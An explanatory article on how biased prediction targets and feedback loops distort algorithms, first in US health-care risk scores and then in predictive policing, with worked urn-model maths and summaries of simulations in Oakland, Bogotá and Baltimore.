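The condition means that, among people who are alike in X, Z rises with the recorded target Y′ but falls with the real outcome Y, or the reverse. If Y′ differs from Y only by random error unrelated to the inputs, dropping Z does not help, and the usual advice to include more information is sound. In practice, builders can rarely check the condition because they have no record of Y.

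The hospital result shows that cleaning inputs can reduce the harm from a bad target, but cleaning might have helped less with the commercial score. The larger model in the comparison used race, which the commercial score did not, so part of the gain may have come from removing race.

Other technical fixes may also help. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same problem in a nationally representative survey. Simple bias-mitigation methods significantly narrowed the gap in health between the Black and white people their models placed in the top tenth.

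### Better targets have faults of their own

A count of chronic conditions is a closer measure of need than cost is, but it also depends on access to care. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained to predict diagnosed diabetes underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients in the manufacturer's data also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 48,772 conditions, and the new target may have closed less of it than the reported 84%.

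In their own diabetes example, Coots and colleagues use a target that combines a survey's blood test with people's answers about past diagnoses. They warn that a target based on the answers alone could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. The hospital's laboratory results can only partly replace the survey's blood test, because they exist only for patients who were tested.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not settle who should get a place. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most, and assume that these are the sickest. But some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse. Predicting benefit directly is harder, and it can introduce a new bias. Coots and colleagues describe a lung cancer screening model that predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter life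 expectancy, partly because of differences in income and where they live, so the model may predict a smaller benefit for them.

They review seven health algorithms and argue mainly that designers should judge an algorithm by its effects on patients, not by whether it selects equal shares of each group. At a cutoff of 2% risk, one lung cancer model would select 62% of white and 74% of Black people in a trial population for screening. To bring the Black share down to 62%, a clinic would have to raise the cutoff for Black patients to about 2.6%, and some people who would probably benefit from a scan would not get one. By the same reasoning, whether a larger Black share in the care programme is an improvement depends on whether the additional patients would benefit more than those they replace. The evidence that they would is that they were sicker.

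### Have health systems changed their targets?

Developers have changed what some medical tools predict. According to Coots and colleagues, an early heart-risk calculator predicted only coronary heart disease, not heart failure, which was more common among Black people. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure but leave out race. They also give lower risk estimates than the calculator they replace, which overestimated risk for all groups. Switching to them would reduce the number of American adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs by about 17 million, and would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than white adults. Coots and colleagues think many of these people would lose little, because their risk is close to the point where treatment stops being worthwhile.

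In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He added that many developers still sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs", and proposed that public insurance programmes refuse to accept such labels. According to KFF Health News, he testified that it was unclear whether the company still marketed the algorithm in the 2019 study.

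Nobody appears to have published a count of health systems that have switched targets since then, but researchers have studied how to make the switch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets before anyone builds a full model. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table above, so a hospital could check its target with a fairly small sample.

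Spending also remains the target in Medicare's payments to private plans, a much larger system. The US government pays these plans according to how much it expects each member to cost, so a plan may receive too little for members of groups that the health system has historically spent less on. In *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) adjusted the formula to aim for fairer levels of spending without reducing its overall predictive performance. They caution that changing algorithms cannot eliminate health disparities without other policies.

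Federal political pressure for such changes has weakened. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in its brief *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) that the Trump administration has reduced or eliminated equity requirements for AI in health care and is challenging strict state rules against bias.

Hospitals and medical societies have put much of their effort into a different reform, removing race as an input to clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions abandoning tools that use it. That reform would not have helped the Black patients who were passed over in the 2019 study, because the score used to select patients did not include race.

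## How predictive policing forms a feedback loop from accurate records

Unlike the hospital, a police department rarely has a better prediction target to switch to. Its forecasts also affect which offences its officers discover next.

A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs shape the records or people it later learns from. In a runaway feedback loop, each round moves decisions further from the true rates, for example until all patrols go to one area. Predictive policing is the main example, and fairly simple mathematics shows that its loop can run away even if every record is accurate and no officer is prejudiced.

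### From crime reports to a patrol map

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will be recorded, and person-based predictive policing forecasts who will commit crime or be a victim of it. The loop is easiest to follow in place-based systems. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes several, including Precobs, a German program that forecasts burglaries, and CAS, a nationwide Dutch police system that grades squares of 125 by 125 metres by their risk of crime. Vendors usually keep their methods secret. The American PredPol is a partial exception, because researchers including its co-founder George Mohler published the underlying model. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), PredPol put that model into operation, though outsiders cannot tell how closely the later commercial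 product follows it.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a daily routine tested in Los Angeles. Police staff entered each new burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle into the department's database. Once an hour, software sent the date, time, type and address of new crimes to a server. At 4 a.m. the server re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of records. It divided the territory into boxes 150 metres square, ranked them by predicted crime and put the top 20 on a map. Commanders printed the map for roll call, and officers patrolled the boxes when they were free. In Foothill, a division of 119 square kilometres, the 20 boxes covered 0.38% of the land. The next morning's calculation included the crimes entered that day.

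The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. Burglary has a similar pattern, as a break-in often precedes others close by. For box n at time t, the model predicts a crime rate of:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one.

- **μₙ** is the background rate, which is high in boxes with many recorded crimes over the past year.
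- **θ** is the size of the aftershock, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off.
- **ω** sets how fast the extra risk fades.
- **t − tᵢ** is the time since the earlier crime.

Suppose, using invented values, that a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary, the predicted rate jumps by θω, or 0.03, to 0.05 crimes a day. The extra risk halves about every seven days and adds up to 0.3 crimes over all future days. Those crimes can have aftershocks too, but the chain dies out as long as θ is below 1.

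Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software starts with a guess at the parameters. It uses the guess to calculate the probability that each crime followed from each earlier one, then uses those probabilities to improve the parameters. It repeats the two steps until the parameters stop changing much.

The formula does not use race, income or information about any individual, although location can still be a proxy for race. It also does not include where officers were. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for police interrupting a chain of crimes. It also does not account for police adding to the records by being there. If officers stand on one corner every night and record three drug offences, the formula treats that corner the same as one where they recorded three in a single visit.

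### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces this cycle to a model simple enough to solve. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. The department adds another ball of the same colour only when the officer finds a crime.

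An area's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of the records. This rule is less extreme than the one in Los Angeles, where the map showed only the 20 highest-scoring boxes, even if the 21st scored almost as high.

The model also assumes, generously, that officers invent no crimes and look equally hard in both areas. If a crime happens in area A on 10% of days, an officer who goes there finds a crime on 10% of visits. The records are accurate for the area visited each day, but contain nothing about the other area.

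Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, with a rate of λ, and that A has a share x of the balls. When the department next adds a ball, the probability that it is red is:

xλ / [xλ + (1 − x)λ] = x

The crime rate cancels out, so the records reflect only where the officer has been. If A has 70% of the balls, it will on average get 70% of the new ones, and nothing moves the split towards the correct 50%. Chance finds early on can shift the split either way. As balls accumulate, each new one changes the split less, so it settles wherever it happens to be.

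Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to describe where A's share of the balls settles. If the urn starts with *a* red balls for area A and *b* black balls for area B, A's final share is a random draw from the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, A's final share will be between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. If A starts with 80 balls and B with 20, A's final share will average 80% and will usually be within eight points of that, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. If the officer had chosen an area each morning by tossing a fair coin, the records would have approached an even split.

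This case partly supports the data-centred view. A department that started with 1,000 records from each area would usually stay within about two percentage points of an even split. Good starting records would protect it from most of the randomness, and biased ones would do lasting damage.

### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The correct split would give B 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, 52.4% of the new ones will belong to B on average, which moves B's share in the right direction. But B then gets more patrols, which produce more records. By the time B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones:

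(0.6 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.623

Whatever the current split, the odds that a new ball belongs to B are 1.1 times the odds that an existing ball does. B's share of new balls is therefore always larger than its share of old ones, so the split keeps shifting toward B even after it passes the correct value. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100% with probability 1. This limit doesn't depend on the starting records, so it holds even if A begins with nearly all the balls.

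The number of crimes the department finds in B depends on the crime rate there multiplied by the number of patrol visits, but the department treats that number as a measure of crime alone.

Whether the result is a mistake depends partly on the purpose of the patrols. A commander who wants one officer to find as many crimes as possible should always choose B, because 11% is more than 10%. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area with a given percentage of the crime should get that percentage of the police. By that standard the result is a mistake, because residents of B bear almost all of the stops and searches over a difference of one percentage point. Under either aim, the commander's file will be misleading, because it will eventually look as if almost all crime happens in B.

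### How fast the split moves

A limit describes what happens over unlimited time, but a police department operates for a finite time. Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of urns of this kind, that the losing colour keeps gaining balls indefinitely even as its share tends to zero, so the officer never abandons area A completely.

Ensign and colleagues do not calculate how long the takeover would take at rates of 10% and 11%, but a theorem in Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) makes a rough estimate possible. In the long run, the number of balls of the faster colour grows as a fixed power of the number of the slower colour. The power is the ratio of their rates, here 1.1. If each area starts with 100 records and grows at its average speed, then:

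B/100 = (A/100)^1.1

By this calculation, when B has 1,000,000 records, A has about 433,000, a split of only 70 to 30. Reaching that point would take around 13 million patrol visits. A split of 90 to 10 would require more than three trillion records.

A larger gap between the areas skews the split much sooner. If officers found crime on 20% of visits to B instead of 11%, the same method would give a split of 90 to 10 after only 9,000 records, from fewer than 50,000 visits. The correct split would be 67 to 33.

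These estimates apply to an urn from which no balls are removed, while PredPol's model used only recent records. Ensign and colleagues therefore also simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The urn started with 609 balls for one area and 379 for another, representing the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. They based the true crime rates on separate estimates of drug use, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each, updating the urn only with crimes that officers discovered. The share of patrols sent to the area with the higher crime rate converged to 100%.

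Discarding records speeds up the loop because it keeps the file small. With fewer than four new balls a day and a daily loss of 1%, the Oakland urn shrinks to fewer than 400 balls, so each new ball shifts the split much more than it would in an urn of a million. By the same average-growth method, the areas with rates of 10% and 11% would take roughly 23 years to move from an even split to 90 to 10 if records last a year on average.

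When areas have similar crime rates, real deployments may therefore never reach the extreme result, but the distortion begins much earlier. In the urn that keeps every record, B's share passes the correct 52.4% when the file contains only about 550 records, and from then on each new batch makes the forecast worse on average.

### Adding crimes that victims report

So far the urn model has included only discovered incidents, which are recorded because an officer was there to see them. Police also learn of incidents from victims and witnesses. These reported incidents can weaken the loop because people can call from areas with no patrols.

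Ensign and colleagues add reports to the model by giving discoveries a weight w_d and reports a weight w_r, which together equal 1. They assume that reports from each area also arrive at the true crime rate. Let A be the quieter area, with a share x of the balls. On an average day the urn gains:

- for A: w_d × x × λ_A + w_r × λ_A
- for B: w_d × (1 − x) × λ_B + w_r × λ_B

Only the discoveries depend on x, the share of patrols. The split stops moving when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Setting these equal gives a quadratic equation, whose relevant solution is:

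x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r λ_A / Δ)

where Δ = w_d(λ_B − λ_A) and ν = ½ + w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / (2Δ).

For the two Oakland areas, λ_A is 2.82 and λ_B is 3.69. With equal weights of 0.5, Δ is 0.435 and ν is 4.241, so:

x* = 4.241 − √(17.989 − 3.241) ≈ 0.401

The busier area ends up with 59.9% of patrols and the quieter one with 40.1%. To match the crime, the busier area would get 56.7%. It would have ended up with 100% if only discoveries were counted, so including reports removes most of the distortion. The table applies the same formula to other weights.

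| Weight on discoveries | Long-run share of patrols for the busier Oakland area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

How much the loop matters therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Insurance claims give people a good reason to report a stolen car, but the buyer and seller of a drug rarely call the police. A forecast of car theft would be near the top of the table and a forecast of drug offences near the bottom.

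Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that feedback does little harm only if the department largely ignores discoveries or if the areas have similar crime rates, and that forecasts are of little use when the rates are similar. This seems too strong for their Oakland example, where crime differs by about 30% between the two areas, the department gives discoveries half the weight, and the final error is about three percentage points. However, they suspect that the result would be worse in practice because the example assumes accurate reporting.

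They also tested a version of PredPol's own model on the Oakland data. Each day the model learned from the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulated department chose one of the two areas at random, with probability proportional to its predicted crime. In 300 year-long runs, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct split. Even with many reported incidents in the data, the model seemed susceptible to runaway feedback. The urn model's error was small at equal weights, but this may not be true of a more complicated forecasting model.

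### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights examined the forecasting method's effect more directly by simulating a city with two districts and about 200 crimes a month. One version sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, as in the urn model. Another used naive Bayes, a simple learning algorithm, to predict each district's share of the next day's crime.

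The districts had the same true crime rate, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. Under the proportional rule, that split stayed the same for the whole simulation. This agrees with the urn model, in which a starting imbalance persists when crime rates are equal. With naive Bayes, the district that started with 80% of the patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks.

The agency then started naive Bayes from an even split, with no difference between the districts, but still ended up sending every patrol to one of them. Each district received all the patrols in five of the ten runs. Reaching that point took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in another. Logistic regression, another common method, behaved the same way.

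The agency blames overfitting, in which a model treats chance patterns in its training data as real. If one district happens to have a few more recorded crimes, the algorithm predicts a larger difference than the records justify. More patrols then go there and find more crimes, which seems to confirm the prediction. A proportional rule does not exaggerate small differences like this, but it also produced a runaway feedback loop when true crime rates differed between districts and few or no victims reported crimes.

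Runaway loops sometimes concentrated patrols in the district with less crime. All the patrols could end up there when nobody reported crimes and offences were easier to see in that district. Most of the patrols could also go there if the two districts had similar true crime rates but residents of the lower-crime district were more than twice as likely to report a crime.

A larger simulation applied an earthquake model like PredPol's to a city of 25 areas. Each day, the simulation sent five times as many police to the five areas with the highest forecasts as to the others. When all 25 areas had equal crime but five began with more recorded crime, the forecasts for those five rose over a simulated year and the forecasts for the rest fell. Even when the model started with an unbiased history, in which recorded rates equalled true rates, it concentrated on the top five areas and overestimated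 their crime. A version based on car thefts in 138 parts of Berlin also overestimated crime in the top 20.

In the unbiased-history simulation, the model started with accurate, representative data, and its errors grew after the police began to act on its forecasts. Their use of the forecasts made the later data unrepresentative. Someone could still call this a data problem, but cleaning the original data could not have prevented it.

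These simulations rely on strong assumptions, though. The agency assumed that police record only a third of crimes and that a visit makes police five times as likely to detect a crime. It acknowledges that it chose the fivefold figure itself and that real detection rates could vary between neighbourhoods. The figure seems high for car theft, since owners usually notice a missing car whether or not a patrol passes, and a smaller effect would weaken the loop.

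The simulated city also ran fully automatically, so nobody could question an instruction to send all patrols to one of two identical districts. In a real department, commanders can overrule the forecast and officers respond to emergency calls elsewhere. The 25-area simulation always selected five top areas, so patrols would have been somewhat concentrated even with perfect forecasts. The better evidence of a feedback loop is that the predicted crime rates moved away from the true ones.

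The agency concluded that removing bias from the historical data does not seem very effective on its own. It had more success with regularisation, a standard technique that penalises extreme predictions and makes the model less sensitive to small differences. The penalty needs careful tuning, because a weak one leaves the feedback loop in place and a very strong one makes the forecasts too similar to be useful.

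### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a fix for the double counting. When an officer finds a crime, the department draws another ball from the urn and adds the new record only if this ball has the colour of the other area. The department therefore discards a larger share of the discoveries from the area it patrols more often.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates of 10%, but A gets 90% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 10 crimes in 100 visits to B. If the department kept every record, A would appear to have nine times as much crime as B. Under the repair, the department keeps 10% of the discoveries from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine records from each.

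The general proof takes one line for each area. If A has a share x of the balls, the chance on a given day that the officer goes to an area, finds a crime there and keeps the record is:

- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), which cancels in their ratio. New records therefore arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current split of patrols. At rates of 10% and 11%, B's share of the urn moves towards 52.4% and stays there.

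Survey statisticians have long used the same principle. If a survey interviews one group nine times as often as another, analysts give each answer from that group a ninth of the weight. The standard method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each observation by one over the probability of collecting it. A police department could do this instead of discarding records. In the example, 90 discoveries divided by 0.9 and 10 discoveries divided by 0.1 both give 100.

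Reported incidents do not depend on patrols, so the department should apply this filter only to incidents that officers discover, and count reports from each area in full whether or not an officer went there. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, the repaired urn converged on the correct Oakland split, both with and without reports. Filtering the inputs to PredPol's model in the same way, without changing the model itself, made its noisy forecasts fluctuate around the correct split.

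Filtering the data in this way counts against the strong version of the argument, that no repair to the data can remove the harm. The police still forecast crime and patrol according to the forecasts, but the filter stops the feedback loop from running away, at least in the model. The repair does support the weaker claim that cleaning the original file is not enough. The filter has to be applied every time new discoveries come in, and it requires the probability that the department would send an officer to each area. A crime file alone does not contain that information, so someone with only the file could not make the correction.

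The department must also keep visiting every area. If crime rates were equal and patrols were split 99 to 1, the filter would keep only about two of every 100 discoveries, and learning would be very slow. An area with no patrols would produce no discoveries to reweight. Ensign and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the patrol area at random, so both areas always had some chance of a visit. A fixed list of the top 20 boxes gives the other boxes no chance of a visit. Foothill had more than 5,000 boxes, so the repair would have depended on routine patrols outside the listed boxes and on good records of where those patrols went. Ensign and colleagues expect their method to extend to many areas, but warn that very small probabilities could cause technical difficulties.

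*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) gives a more general reason to think that police will have difficulty learning a fair allocation when what they observe depends on where they send officers. Without any assumptions about how crime is distributed, an algorithm that guarantees a fair result must send very large numbers of officers to each group in turn. If the number of offenders follows a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson distribution often used for counts of random events, a simpler algorithm can repeatedly make the best allocation for its current estimates and eventually reach a fair one. A department must therefore either use many patrols to learn where crime occurs or rely on an assumption that could be wrong.

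The repair's most doubtful requirement is that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose A and B both have a crime on 10% of days, but half the crimes in A happen indoors, where a patrol cannot see them. An officer then finds a crime on 5% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. The filter corrects perfectly for the number of visits, but the urn settles at 33% for A and 67% for B instead of an even split. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports do not match the true crime rates, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

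To correct for this as well, a department would need to know what fraction of offences its officers detect in each area. Police files can't show this, because they leave out the offences that officers missed. Surveys that ask a random sample of residents about crimes they experienced, including those they never reported, can fill part of the gap. These surveys work much better for burglary than for drug dealing, where there may be no victim to ask.

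## Police discoveries, victim reports and simulated cities

Companies that sell forecasting software answer the criticism about feedback loops by saying they leave out drug offences and rely on crimes that victims report. Researchers have tested both the criticism and the defence with simulations, because no city has a complete record of its crime.

### Drug records in Oakland

In the best-known criticism, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland. They also estimated how many drug users actually lived in each square of a grid by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Some people lie in health surveys, but they have more reason to hide drug use from the police.

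Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, which have largely non-white and low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm then forecast drug crime for every day of 2011, and the researchers counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The rate for people of other races was 1.5 times the white rate.

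Feedback did not cause this gap, because the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to the records. In a second test, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and used the extra crimes to make later forecasts. Those forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the algorithm had already targeted.

The second test therefore combines biased records with feedback, and cannot show what feedback would do to good records. Lum argued in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that acting on the forecasts would make even representative data unrepresentative. The urn model supports that, but the Oakland simulation did not test it. The simulation's feedback was also fairly mild, so the twofold racial gap is mainly evidence of the effect bad data can have. A square that police targeted every day would gain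 only a fifth more records, whereas in the urn model without victims' reports, an area with no patrols gains none.

### The vendors' defence

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded that the company did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) added that Oakland did not use PredPol, so the result was hypothetical. PredPol (2019) said in a blog post that its information came "directly from the victim of the crime itself".

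Leaving out drug crimes makes sense because drug arrest counts partly measure how hard police are looking. The Presley Center (2026), a crime research centre at the University of California, Riverside, notes that American drug arrests rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million in 2000, as police expanded the War on Drugs.

Relying on victims' reports should also nearly stop the loop. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes around 80% of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6% to police at the scene. If police discoveries made up 6% of the records in the Oakland urn model, the busier area would end up with about 57.1% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used similar reasoning to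 choose which crimes to forecast.

Police departments did not always follow the rule. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, examined PredPol's predictions for 38 American agencies and found that four had used the software to predict drug crimes. MacDonald said the company advised against this but let agencies decide. The police chief of Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall any such advice. The crime feeds also included incidents reported by officers. The deputy chief in Elgin, Illinois, said the forecasts there used emergency calls as well as incidents that led to arrests at a housing complex, including some arrests for trespassing.

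The defence works only if somebody enforces the rule, and PredPol's position seems to have changed too. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes a 2012 email to San Francisco's police that lists drug crime among "the crimes we predict".

Police decide whether to record a victim's report. PredPol's co-founder Brantingham tested how much this discretion could distort forecasts by adding or removing between 2% and 20% of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* reports that, in his tests, adding 10% noticeably changed the model's parameters, while removing crimes had a noticeable effect only when the bias was substantial. Small distortions by officers may therefore matter less than large differences in how often victims call the police.

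### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated those differences in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They assumed that the vendors' rule holds perfectly and that the model is given no data on crimes discovered by police.

The researchers used a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. They generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre grid squares where it predicted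 the most crime.

The model given all the crimes assigned each district about the right number of hotspots. The model given only the reported crimes did much worse. It assigned Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, only 20.4% of the hotspots it should have had, and Kennedy, where 28% reported, 126.1%. On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, needed 2.7 times as much crime to become a hotspot as a square in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, so PredPol's formula was not the cause.

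Akpinar and colleagues tried correcting the forecasts by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This produced roughly the right number of hotspots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. If one square in Usaquén has 20 crimes and another has 10, and each victim has a 13% chance of reporting, the quieter square will have at least as many reports about a third of the time. Dividing both forecasts by 0.13 doesn't change which is higher. A finer correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes happened.

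Officers may also ignore a good correction. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment with 182 captains in Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crimes reported in each of two fictitious neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported there, then guessed which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who ignored those rates also tended to ignore the algorithm.

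It is hard to predict who will be harmed by forecasts based on victims' reports. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is working and lower class. The researchers found no clear relationship between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. In the United States, The Markup cites federal surveys in which white victims of violent crime were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and higher-income people reported less often than low-income people. Forecasts based on those reports would tend to send too many patrols to poorer and non-white areas, even if none of the records came from officers.

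The Bogotá simulation shows that victim reports can produce biased forecasts without a feedback loop. It does not show whether they can also produce a loop, because the simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting. Akpinar and colleagues point out that real patrols might affect both. If patrols deter crime, reports will fall and the forecast may move officers away from a place where they were preventing it. Reporting might also fall if residents come to distrust the police. Both effects would move patrols away from heavily policed areas, the opposite of a runaway loop, though the forecasts could still be wrong.

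Excluding police discoveries therefore removes the main cause of the loop but leaves the ordinary problem of incomplete data. Complete data would solve it, because the model trained on all the crimes performed well, but no police department can get a complete record of crime.

### Hotspots from random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, attribute more of the bias to the model. PredPol's formula assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely. To test the formula where this assumption is false, they placed simulated crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so that every cell was equally dangerous.

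In the simulation, police recorded 30% of crimes as a baseline, and more in cells with high forecasts. Within 48 simulated days, the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one. Chance differences between the cells were enough to start this feedback loop.

The researchers concluded that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data. But when they ran the same model without records generated by police, it correctly treated the random crime as background. They wrote that the reinforcement cycles "stem from the police dispatch informed by PredPol". These findings are better evidence against how police used the model than against the model itself. The split also did not appear when the baseline was higher and patrols added fewer records.

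Semsar and colleagues, who wrote the comparative simulation study, object that police in Chapman and colleagues' study went only to the ten highest-ranked areas, so the hotspots may reflect a shortage of patrols rather than a biased model. But Chapman and colleagues describe a different method, in which crime recording rises gradually with the forecast across the whole grid.

A version of the objection still holds. The extra recording in a cell depended on how many standard deviations its forecast was from the average, and reached its maximum at two above. Even if all the forecasts were nearly identical, the cells with the highest forecasts would get the full increase. The rule for sending police would therefore turn tiny differences in forecasts into large differences in recording, whatever the model predicted.

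The other objection is that removing the police records changed the data but not the model. To show that the model caused the problem, the researchers would have needed to test a different model with the same rule for recording crimes. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights did compare methods in its simulations, and naive Bayes moved further and further from an even split where crime was equal. The choice of model probably matters, but the random-crime experiment is weak evidence that it does.

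### 300 days in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues tested whether PredPol was any worse than the usual alternative, hotspot mapping, which smooths past crimes into a map of where they are most dense. They compared PredPol with two such maps, one using the last month of crimes and the other a longer history, starting with a year.

They simulated 300 days in Baltimore from January 2019, using the crimes in the city's public database. There were eight settings, one for each combination of:

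- 40 or 400 officers
- all crime types or only aggravated assault
- records that included victims' reports or only police discoveries.

They ran each setting 20 times. Each day, officers went where the method sent them, and the crimes they detected were used in the next day's forecast. In half of the settings, 40% of all crimes were also recorded through victim reports.

The chance that police detect a crime in a neighbourhood with k officers is:

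P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance that any one officer detects a crime, which the researchers set at 0.5. A crime goes undetected only if every officer misses it. Two officers both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one detects it with probability 0.75. The last column of the table also accounts for the 40% chance of a report.

| Officers in the neighbourhood | Chance that police detect a crime | Chance that it enters the file by either route |
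|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 92.5% |

Each additional officer adds less to the crime records than the one before. Victim reports also limit how misleading the records can become. If the records count each crime once, a neighbourhood full of officers can have at most 2.5 times as many new records as an equally dangerous one with no officers. Without victim reports, the neighbourhood with no officers would have no new records.

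Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol led officers to detect the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime in six of the eight. It also spread police most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six.

But PredPol's advantage shrank over time. Its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, while the one-month map's did so in six and the longer map's in three. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings. A department that tested PredPol for a few weeks might reasonably choose it and regret it a year later, although the simulation was too short to show whether PredPol would have ended up worse overall.

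The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the researchers included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly allocated police to Black neighbourhoods. With all crime types, patrols gradually shifted towards majority-white neighbourhoods in most settings, and the places PredPol most often over-policed included the mostly white neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

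This drift could make the system look as if it was becoming fairer. If patrols started out concentrated in Black neighbourhoods and moved towards white ones, the racial gap narrowed at first, but it might have widened in the other direction if the simulation had continued. In every case where the gap narrowed, patrols were shifting from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's.

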